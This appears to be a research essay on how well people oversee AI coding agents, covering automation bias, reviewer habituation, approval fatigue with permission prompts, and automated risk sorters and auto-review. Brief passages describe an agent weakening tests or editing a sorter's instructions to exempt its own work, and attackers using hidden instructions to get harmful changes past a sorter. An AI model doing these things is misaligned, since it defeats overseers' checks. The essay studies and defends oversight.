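Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before they use AI advice, which they call cognitive forcing. To keep people from copying the advice immediately, each method withheld it until they had made an initial decision, waited, or asked to see it. Those who decided first could then revise their decision. In an experiment with 199 participants, who chose ingredient substitutions for meals, cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice more than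 adding explanations alone did.

Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so the method gives less help to those who may need it most. A team that introduced it could expect complaints and attempts to get around it, such as typing a first answer without thinking.

The participants were not experts, and choosing an ingredient is much quicker than reviewing a pull request. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried a similar approach with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a reading first didn't lengthen the task.

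The radiologists changed their threshold for accepting advice but became no better at telling good advice from bad. The new threshold may still be useful if agents' mistakes have serious consequences. For code, the equivalent is for the approver to write down her own concerns before opening the review agent's comments. This addresses omissions more directly than a warning does, because she has to search the whole change before anything directs her to particular lines. However, she loses the time the comments might have saved her.

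### Explanations and warnings about particular answers

There is little good evidence that explanations help reviewers spot bad advice by exposing the weak step. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested language models' explanations. Physicians diagnosed a case on their own, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, physicians were much more likely to stay at the same level or get worse on the second attempt (the study counted these outcomes together), and seeing the reasoning didn't help. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio interval of about 6 to more than 5,000. The physicians did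 rate the biased answers lower, so they noticed that something was wrong but couldn't use their doubts to improve their diagnosis.

An agent's pull request description is also an explanation, and it can mislead in the same way. The agent would help the reviewer more by supplying something they can check, such as a test that fails on the old revision or the raw data behind a figure.

Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. A randomly assigned half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest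 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light combined the ratings of three language models from different families to show physicians which recommendations to doubt. The trial calls this a behavioural nudge, but the light gave physicians new information as well as a reminder to be careful. That information can raise sensitivity, whereas the "Verify" prompt marked every instruction alike. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the light, because the same physicians also saw the benchmark figure.

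A team could give approvers a similar signal by having several models rate a review agent's findings. This would take extra computation, and the team would have to trust another machine. Models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with exam questions, and the light would show green for any error that all three raters shared. The researchers who tested the signal planted the errors, and other models may recognise planted errors more easily than errors a model makes by itself.

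### Known targets in the queue

Other remedies are meant to make faults seem less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes early experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried several remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was to insert short bursts of trials with frequent targets and tell people after each of these trials whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it lowered the threshold for reporting a target.

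In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among L shapes in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and not from feedback alone.

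The known targets helped mainly with targets that looked like them. When students searched for both T and O, the gain for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the known targets. Eye tracking showed that similar shapes drew the students' attention, but the students didn't inspect more items. If code review works the same way, planting off-by-one errors would help reviewers notice other off-by-one errors but would do little to help them notice a missing permission check. The method also takes time. One display in six was planted in the experiment, and a team that planted a fault in every sixth change would spend a sixth of its review effort on changes it never meant to merge.

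Airport security inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives less support for doing the same in medicine, because inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect. One was showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Filming people improved detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets. A forced delay before the response did not eliminate the effect either. A code platform could easily copy these measures, for instance by showing which files a reviewer hasn't opened or disabling the approve button for five minutes. Such features could catch a reviewer who hasn't looked at all, but in the experiments the measures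 did not help people who were looking and no longer expected to find anything.

Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which falsely telling people that some of their correct "nothing there" answers had been misses made them find more of the rare targets. In a mammogram task, exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. An employer using this method would have to lie to its reviewers, who would trust its feedback less once they found out.

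### When people reject good advice

Reviewers sometimes accept too little machine advice, although remedies that make them more sceptical assume they accept too much. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 who took part, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with conventional resources.

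Physicians would therefore have done much better by copying the model's answers. Part of the gap may come from prompting, since the researchers wrote careful prompts for the model's solo run, while the physicians had to write their own. But the whole gap is hard to explain unless physicians sometimes saw a better answer than their own and didn't use it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found one reason for such behaviour in *Algorithm Aversion*: people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on its forecasts, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Approvers see agents make mistakes every week, so they may come to dismiss sound findings as well as wrong ones. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, developers rejected most of the agents' code suggestions, often for reasons other than an error. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable,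 since a correct suggestion isn't always worth making.

People and models can also do better together than either does alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either unaided students or the model alone. To beat the model, they must have rejected some of its wrong answers while keeping most of its right ones, which is also what an approver at a gate has to do.

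Reliance on machines also doesn't always show up in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations, in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment and others didn't. A classifier did barely better than guessing at telling the two groups' notes apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. It doesn't show that the physicians would have caught a wrong assessment, because the analysis compared their notes, not their responses to planted errors.

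## What the records of real reviews show

Code platforms hold records of millions of real reviews, including the time, verdict and comments of each. These records are better evidence of what reviewers do than of how many faults they miss, because nobody has marked which of the approved changes were faulty. In experiments, by contrast, researchers know which advice is wrong because they planted the errors.

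### Silent approvals before agents

Reviewers often approved changes without comment even before AI agents wrote many of them. Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, studied pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without comments. (LGTM means "looks good to me".) Examining reviews by hand, they judged the comment-free ones superficial 3.5 times as often as the others. Pull request authors also tended to add more commits after a silent approval, so reviewers may never have seen some of the merged code.

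It is less clear that silence led to worse software. Gön and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people reopened the issue that a pull request claimed to resolve. The reopening rate is a crude measure of quality, because a change can resolve its own issue and break something else.

Graphite, which sells a review tool, reports a similar pattern in *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review*. In its data from January 2023 onward, reviewers approved 46% of merged pull requests without commenting. For 8.4% of merged pull requests, several reviewers approved and none commented.

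### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people review agents' work less strictly as they get used to it. It uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a kind of bookmark). The sample is the 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, a median of 17 each.

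The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal parts, or deciles. They then pooled everyone's first decile, everyone's second, and so on.

| Measure | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

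The other reviews, 61% in the first decile and 52% in the last, contained comments but no verdict. A reviewer who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it adds one approval and two comment-only reviews to these figures. The approval rate is therefore much lower than the share of pull requests that somebody eventually approved, and it can rise simply because changes need fewer rounds of review.

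The shift looks smaller when the researchers compare the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% didn't change.

The median time from opening a pull request to a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. This includes the time a pull request waits before anyone looks at it, so it doesn't show how long people spent reading.

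To find out whether reviewers had become more lenient with everybody, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of people's pull requests in the same repositories. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' changes and 37.8% for people's. By June, the rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about 10 points higher. Although 728 people reviewed both kinds of changes, the comparison pools all the reviews and doesn't track individual reviewers. It is still fairly good evidence that the rise in approval rates was specific to agents' work.

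### Earned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that agents' changes deserve more trust. A growing backlog may have made them slower to start reviews and more inclined to approve. Or they may have become habituated, and stopped examining new changes closely after seeing many harmless ones.

The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because reviewers who approved more over time also tended to comment less (the rank correlation between the two changes was −0.56). Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote an average of 0.48 fewer comments per review than before, while those whose rate stayed about the same wrote slightly more. The researchers argue that reviewers who had simply come to trust the agents would have approved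 more changes but inspected them just as closely.

Comments are a poor measure of inspection, though, because people mostly comment when they want something changed. Suppose that approving reviews contain no inline comments. The 72.1% of reviews in the first decile that didn't approve would then average about 1.40 comments each. At the same rate, with 57.6% of reviews not approving, the average across all reviews in the last decile would be 0.81. The actual average was 0.79. The same calculation predicts 14.9 words per review, and the actual figure was 13.5.

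Some approvals do carry comments, so this overstates the effect. But the rise in approvals, whatever its cause, could still explain much of the fall in comments. If it does, that part of the fall isn't separate evidence that people looked less carefully.

The main gap in the study, which its authors acknowledge, is that it didn't measure how good the agents' code was over time. All four agents that they analysed separately were updated during 2025. If the code improved, that would produce the same patterns that the study found, even with careful reviewers. They would have approved more of the agents' code and found less to comment on, and their approval of people's code wouldn't have risen.

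Yu and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking the size of pull requests, which hardly changed, but pull requests of the same size can differ in quality. They also estimated, for each reviewer, whether experience or the calendar date better predicted approval. Experience had a positive effect for 65% of reviewers and the date for only 46%, which suggests that something about the individual reviewer mattered. However, a reviewer's experience grows over time, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two effects reliably.

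Although the longer delays fit the workload explanation, the increase in a reviewer's delay barely correlated with the increase in her approval rate, so a backlog doesn't obviously explain the approvals. In the study, experienced reviewers approved agents' changes more often, but it is still unknown whether they also let more faults through.

### Reviewing and steering

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596 pull requests by agents they examined in the AIDev dataset. Another 22.7% were reviewed only by agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

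These figures make the situation look worse than it is. Duma and colleagues count every pull request without comments as unreviewed, so the 61.4% includes changes that somebody read and approved without commenting. By that rule, nearly two-thirds of the pull requests in the five projects Gön and colleagues studied would also count as unreviewed.

Review rates also depend on which repositories are sampled. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of the people's. Human reviewers took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The low rate of human review in the full set therefore can't be due only to agents having written the code.

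The comments themselves differed more. Instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, made up 25.9% of the human comments on agents' pull requests and 1.6% of those on people's. Apart from these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per pull request by an agent and 0.74 per pull request by a person. A team that counted every human comment as review would overestimate how much its people had evaluated the agents' work.

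Some of those instructions reflect real evaluation. The researchers used a program that classes a comment as steering if it contains an agent's name and a command such as "fix" or "test". If a reviewer of the evaluation script told Copilot to fix the code because it discarded answers beginning with a space, the program would class her comment as steering, even though she had found the fault. It would also class "lgtm" and "thanks" as human review. The difference between 0.43 and 0.74 is therefore a rough estimate of how much less people evaluated agents' changes.

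### More reviews, but fewer independent ones

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed 2,860 public repositories until February 2026. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for people's pull requests, which held steady at about 14%.

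Agarwal and colleagues see this as the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported. Both findings can be true, because one concerns whether anyone reviewed a change and the other concerns the verdict. A project could start reviewing every change but examine each one less closely. Its approval rate could also rise without anyone becoming less careful, because when a project starts to review routine changes that it used to merge without review, most of the new reviews will be approvals.

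There is some evidence that projects chose which changes to review. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 41% of their restructuring of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. It makes sense that bug fixes were reviewed most often of the three, but the high figure for tests is worrying because an agent that weakens a test also weakens the check on its later changes.

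Most of the reviews involved only the person who had asked the agent for the change. The table averages the figures for each project over the whole period.

| Who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

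Whether agents' pull requests get independent review more often than people's depends on whether the person who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer. If she does, because the agent is considered the author, 65.5% of agents' pull requests had independent review, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent is considered her tool, her review is of her own work, and the figure for agents' pull requests falls to 25.4%.

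The lower figure is the one that matters for separation of duties. The person who requested the code can check whether it does what she wanted, but no colleague has agreed that the change should go in. For the same reason, GitHub does not count the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request.

The overlap between requesters and reviewers suggests another explanation for the rising approval rate. Someone who has used an agent for months knows which tasks it handles well and how to describe them, so her later pull requests may be better even if the agent hasn't changed. Approvals would then rise with her experience more than with the calendar date, as Yu and colleagues found, without her reviewing any less carefully.

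Agents' work is also taking longer to merge. Agarwal and colleagues report that its median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026. For people's work, the median rose from about five hours to eight. Either longer queues or more reviewing could explain these increases.

All these studies use the account that reviewed a change to infer that a person reviewed it. That inference would have been wrong for an unknown number of the 71 merges at Bashi AI. The error is probably smaller in the early data than in the 2026 figures, because agents were less capable in 2025.

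### Longer conversations about agents' code

When people do start a discussion about agents' code, it tends to last longer than one about human-written code. Zhong and colleagues compared 6,519 conversations about AI-generated code with 116,874 about human-written code and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on the AI-generated code.

This is some evidence that reviewers don't approve all changes without looking, since a reviewer who did so wouldn't argue over a block of code. But the study covers only conversations that somebody started, so a team could approve most changes silently and discuss the rest at length. A longer discussion can also mean that the agent failed to understand the first comment, and it doesn't necessarily lead to better code. Conversations in which people reviewed human-written code were more often followed by a related change than those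 that involved an agent.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, studies of agents' pull requests that were merged without comments found that code quality did not explain the reviewers' silence. The reasons may be less reassuring, such as trust in the person who submitted the change or a lack of time.

### What reviewers say they check

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Many answers describe stricter review of AI-written code.

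| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases is usually enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They approve and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

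The researchers recruited some of these people from the AIDev dataset, the source of the reviews in the habituation study. By June 2025, reviewers in that dataset approved agents' changes more readily than people's, which is hard to reconcile with the survey. Part of the explanation may be that people tend to describe a difference when asked matched questions about two kinds of author. People may also hold a stricter standard in principle than they apply when they are busy. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labeling a revision as AI-written had no detectable effect on whether developers accepted it.

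The survey offers only weak evidence that distrust fades with practice. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-written pull requests reported a slightly smaller gap in trust (rank correlation −0.13), but this pattern didn't hold when the researchers compared groups with different amounts of experience.

Survey respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they took. Running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones, while writing feedback moved down. GitHub doesn't record when a reviewer runs the program on her own machine. If reviewers have shifted their effort this way, the records could show fewer comments even though reviewers examine the code just as thoroughly.

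Of the respondents who explained their answers, 70.2% said that AI-written changes were harder to approve. The most common reason in that group (40.5%) was that the reviewer had to check whether the change fitted the rest of the project, because the AI didn't know the project's constraints. About 29% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong, and 27% mentioned the size and number of changes.

Agarwal and colleagues analysed less guarded accounts from blogs and Reddit threads. They used language models to label 3,100 documents, then identified by hand the causes and effects that practitioners described. Many writers said that a heavy workload makes reviewers skim and that polished code makes them less careful. Others said that they had become more suspicious of agents' code and read every line. The researchers compare these accounts with academic work, including *More Code, Less Reuse*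 (2026), which they list among studies of people who judge code by how plausible or readable it looks instead of whether it is correct.

Practitioners also said that shallow review can make later review worse, because a reviewer who skims doesn't learn how the code works and is less able to judge the next change to it. This would look like habituation in the records but need a different remedy, since telling her to pay attention wouldn't supply the knowledge she missed. The documents are opinions, often from enthusiasts and vendors, and they can't show how common any of this is.

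### Permission prompts

Coding agents can also have an approval gate while they work. With manual approval, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. This used to be the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode, in which a second model judges each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that constant prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that users approved 93% of the prompts.

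In its August announcement, Anthropic put approvals higher, at 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they do push back on the direction of the work. But the difference doesn't show that they examine plans more carefully than commands, because most commands are routine, and a user can reject a sound plan if she wants something else.

Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

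The company's stronger evidence comes from a test with a known right answer. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

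Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like habituation within a session. However, testers who quickly click through prompts see more of them, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Some of the drop may therefore be because faster testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

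Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall, so they did worse on the commands where a human backup would have been most useful. The estimate is rough because it rests on only six cases, but Yang and colleagues found a similar overlap in code review.

Anthropic published these results to promote auto mode, and the testers were not protecting their own files, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database is at stake. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so differences in their work could explain some of this gap.

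The 13.6% figure is weak evidence of how many faults code reviewers catch, because approving a command takes a second or two, while approving a pull request can take an hour. It does show that people can approve nearly everything and also miss most of what they should refuse, which the 97% figure alone could not show.

### Three users with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent asks three users for permission to run 1,000 commands each, and each user approves 970 of them.

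| User | Dangerous commands | Dangerous ones refused | Safe ones refused | Dangerous ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every command | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| Catches only obvious cases | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

All three have an approval rate of 97%, but the first makes no mistakes and the second might as well not be there. In general, if a share p of the outputs is faulty, and the approver lets through a share m of the faulty ones and refuses a share f of the sound ones, then

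approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p × m.

The approval rate alone can't determine the three unknowns on the right. But if a team has a separate estimate of p, the approval rate sets a minimum for the share of outputs that were faulty and still approved. An approver who refuses 3% of outputs can't have stopped faults in more than 3%, so she approved faulty outputs amounting to at least p − 3% of the total. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. If another team approved 97% of such patches, it would have approved patches that those maintainers would reject in at least about 47% of all cases.

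The same equation shows why a rising approval rate proves little. A reviewer who had stopped reading could produce the two approval rates in the habituation study, but so would a perfect reviewer who gave each change one verdict, if the share of agents' changes that were sound rose from 27.9% to 42.4%.

Rubber-stamping means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal, so evidence of it has to come from changes that deserved refusal. For the reviewers in the habituation study, researchers could draw a random sample of early and late pull requests, both approved and refused, and have fresh reviewers examine them without seeing the dates or verdicts. This would give an estimate of p and m for each period, and the three explanations predict different results:

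- If reviewers' greater trust was earned, p fell, and the approved changes are no more faulty than before.
- If workload was the cause, m is higher in the weeks when a reviewer had a long queue, and falls again when the queue shortens.
- If reviewers became habituated, m rose with the number of agents' changes they had already reviewed, even in quiet weeks.

Fresh reviewers miss faults too, so they would need more time than the original reviewers had, and ideally the means to run the code. Tracing later bug fixes and reversals back to the changes that caused them takes less work. Researchers would have to track the recent changes for as long as the older ones, or the later approvals would look better than they were.

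Records of which files a reviewer opened, and for how long, would help identify the clearest cases of approval without reading. If a reviewer approved a 900-line change within 20 seconds of first seeing it, she didn't read it, even if the code had no faults. A longer visit is much weaker evidence that she did read it, because she may have left the page open while she did something else.

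## Which outputs need a person, and how to measure the gate

Suppose a team's agents produce 200 changes a day, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours a day, which is nine people reviewing for about six hours each. Few developers review that much. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, cites research in which developers at large organisations spent 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. That is 48 to 72 minutes of an eight-hour day, so at that rate the team would need 42 to 63 reviewers.

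Nine full-time reviewers can review 216 changes a day. If the agents produce 240 a day, the queue grows by 24 changes every day until the team adds reviewers, spends less time on each change or lets some through unread. At 400 changes a day, nine reviewers have about eight minutes for each.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that seems to have done all three. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software business from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to merge twice as many pull requests, using AI tools that the company supplied without limits. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Because more people were also contributing, the total rose to 3.1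 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each handled about twice as many pull requests.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a review comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI reviewer reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

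For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. On these percentages, people commented on roughly 65 of the 310, compared with 39 of the earlier 100, so they were reviewing more. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code to read grew faster than the number of pull requests.

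The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because these measures miss faults nobody has noticed and code that has become harder to maintain.

When output grows, much of the extra work falls on reviewers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that 77.8% of the 239 practitioners surveyed said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The survey appears to be the same one reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. The researchers call the work a reviewer inherits "reviewability debt" when a change looks finished but its submitter hasn't explained it, tested it properly or agreed to maintain it.

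A team can return some of that work to submitters. About a third of the 171 respondents who proposed a new rule wanted submitters to supply evidence suited to the kind of change, such as a rollback plan for a database migration. For the fix to the evaluation script, the evidence could be a list of every answer whose score changed. With that list, an approver would see within a minute that answers beginning with a space had lost their marks, which she might miss in 15 minutes of reading the diff.

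### Sorting outputs by risk

Even with better evidence, some reviews cost more than they save. Let p be the share of changes that are faulty when they reach the reviewer, c the share of those faults she would catch, L the loss when a fault escapes, and r the cost of the review. The review pays for itself if

p × c × L > r.

If 2% of changes are faulty, the reviewer catches half of the faults, and a review takes 15 minutes, then review is worthwhile only if L, the loss from a missed fault, exceeds 25 hours of work. Fixing a wrong colour on a settings page takes far less work than that, but fixing a wrong headline result in a published paper takes far more.

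Most sorting rules use features that affect these quantities:

- *Reach*: a fault in code that many programs or papers depend on causes a larger loss.
- *Reversibility*: a team can undo a merge in minutes, but it can't take back deleted data or a number that readers have already cited.
- *Security*: the loss is larger, and p can't be estimated from ordinary changes, because an attacker will choose whichever kind of change nobody reads.
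- *Novelty of the claim*: a group can compare a repeated experiment with the published result, but a new result has nothing to be compared with, so p is higher and the automated checks are weaker.

In the running example, a rerun of a known baseline could be released after automated checks alone, but a person should review the claim that a new training method adds four points.

Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept different kinds of change without further explanation if the tests had passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

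| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The difference in wording between the two questions probably exaggerates the gap between the columns. The order of the rows and the low figure for AI-written restructuring are still useful to anyone writing a sorting rule. Some companies treat restructuring as low risk.

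*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes the system used at Vercel, a web-hosting company. A language model reads each pull request and labels it high or low risk. High-risk changes, such as those to payments, security or infrastructure, need a person's approval. Low-risk changes, which include styling, documentation, tests and restructuring, can merge with an agent's approval. Putting tests in the low-risk group is questionable, because an agent could then weaken a test without a person reading the change.

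Vercel developed the categories with its head of governance, risk and compliance. Neither a change's author nor the agent that wrote it should be able to set the rule. An agent that can edit the sorter's instructions can exempt its own work, so any change to those instructions should need a person's approval. In a research group, somebody with no stake in the result should decide which claims count as new.

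### When the sorter errs

A sorter that wrongly labels a change high risk wastes one review, but if it wrongly labels a change low risk, nobody reads the change. Vercel therefore tuned its sorter to err toward high risk, and it labels 92% of security changes and 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high risk. At that rate, it would still label one or two of every 20 security changes low risk. To limit the damage, fixed rules treat any change to 100 or more files as high risk and always require a person's approval for changes to files with designated owners.

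The model must quote lines from the diff as evidence before it chooses a risk label, and it chooses "low" if it finds no evidence of risk. Quoting lines ties the label to the code, but a missing permission check leaves no line to quote. The model is therefore weakest at catching omissions like this, which tests and scans also tend to miss.

A sorter that approves changes is also a target for attack. Vercel gives the model no tools, strips out invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions, and never lets the agent approve changes from unknown contributors. If the model returns an invalid answer, the change goes to a person. An attacker would still try to get a harmful change labelled low risk, and approval depends only on that label. Vercel is therefore too optimistic when it concludes that a successful attack would, at worst, get one low-risk change approved automatically. The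 rule about owned files would have to stop the harmful change.

### Where companies draw the line

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes how the customer-service software company decides, partly by size, which changes need a human reviewer. Agents approve over 19% of pull requests without one. Separate agents check each change's description, logic, safety and other aspects, and together they refuse to approve large changes. This encourages engineers to submit small ones, which are easier to understand and undo. Any engineer can still ask for a human review, and whoever ships a change has to watch it go live and take responsibility for it.

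Cat Wu of Anthropic says in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) that a human owner reviews every change to the most critical parts of Claude Code, while Claude alone reviews many changes to the product's outer layers. The team took more than six months to reach this arrangement. It dropped human review for particular files once the review agent was catching "100% of the issues there". That figure can only cover issues somebody had found, so a file in which people and the agent missed the same faults would also have met the standard.

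Anthropic has also moved part of its checking until after the merge, because with more than 30,000 merges on its busiest days, it can't lock the shared code while it tests each change in turn. According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, a Japanese news report on its new version-control system, Anthropic concentrates on automated tests that run after the merge and before deployment. The engineers who built the system review the intent of each change instead of reading it line by line. They often had to stop Claude when it broke a core constraint or made the design too elaborate.

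Testing before deployment still protects customers, but colleagues may build on faulty code in the meantime. Abseil's *Continuous Integration*, a chapter from Google's book on software engineering, explains that faults found late take more work to fix because an engineer who doesn't know the change has to investigate and its author has to recall it. Research code may not have a deployment step. If the faulty evaluation script merges at noon, a colleague can run it at one o'clock and put the wrong score in a paper.

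GitHub lets administrators of an enterprise, organisation or repository decide whether Copilot's approval counts, and new commits cancel that approval as they would a person's. Even where its approvals don't count, Copilot now includes in every review an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. A person who reads that assessment before checking the change is primed by it, and primed checks did little to help nurses.

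OpenAI's Auto-review works earlier, while an agent is still on a task. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it. In a typical set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The second agent approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and stops to ask the user in the other three.

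### What their results show

Vercel has published the most outcome data. During its experiment, 671 low-risk changes merged without human review, and none were reverted. Of 513 low-risk changes that people did review, 2 were later reverted (0.39%). At that rate, 671 changes would have no reverts about 7% of the time, so the data show no clear difference between the groups. The groups may also have differed from the start, because engineers could request reviews for the changes they were least sure about.

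The 58% in the title is hard to reproduce from these numbers. People reviewed 43% of low-risk changes, so the other 57% had no human review, but those would be a smaller share of all changes. The practice may have grown since the experiment.

Vercel also reports that large, high-risk changes now wait 9.0 hours for a first review instead of 24.7, and that reviewers raise security concerns more often. But the share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%, even though reviewers' workload had fallen by more than half. The only incident that led to a rollback came from a change that the sorter had correctly labelled high risk, but the person who approved it did not catch the fault.

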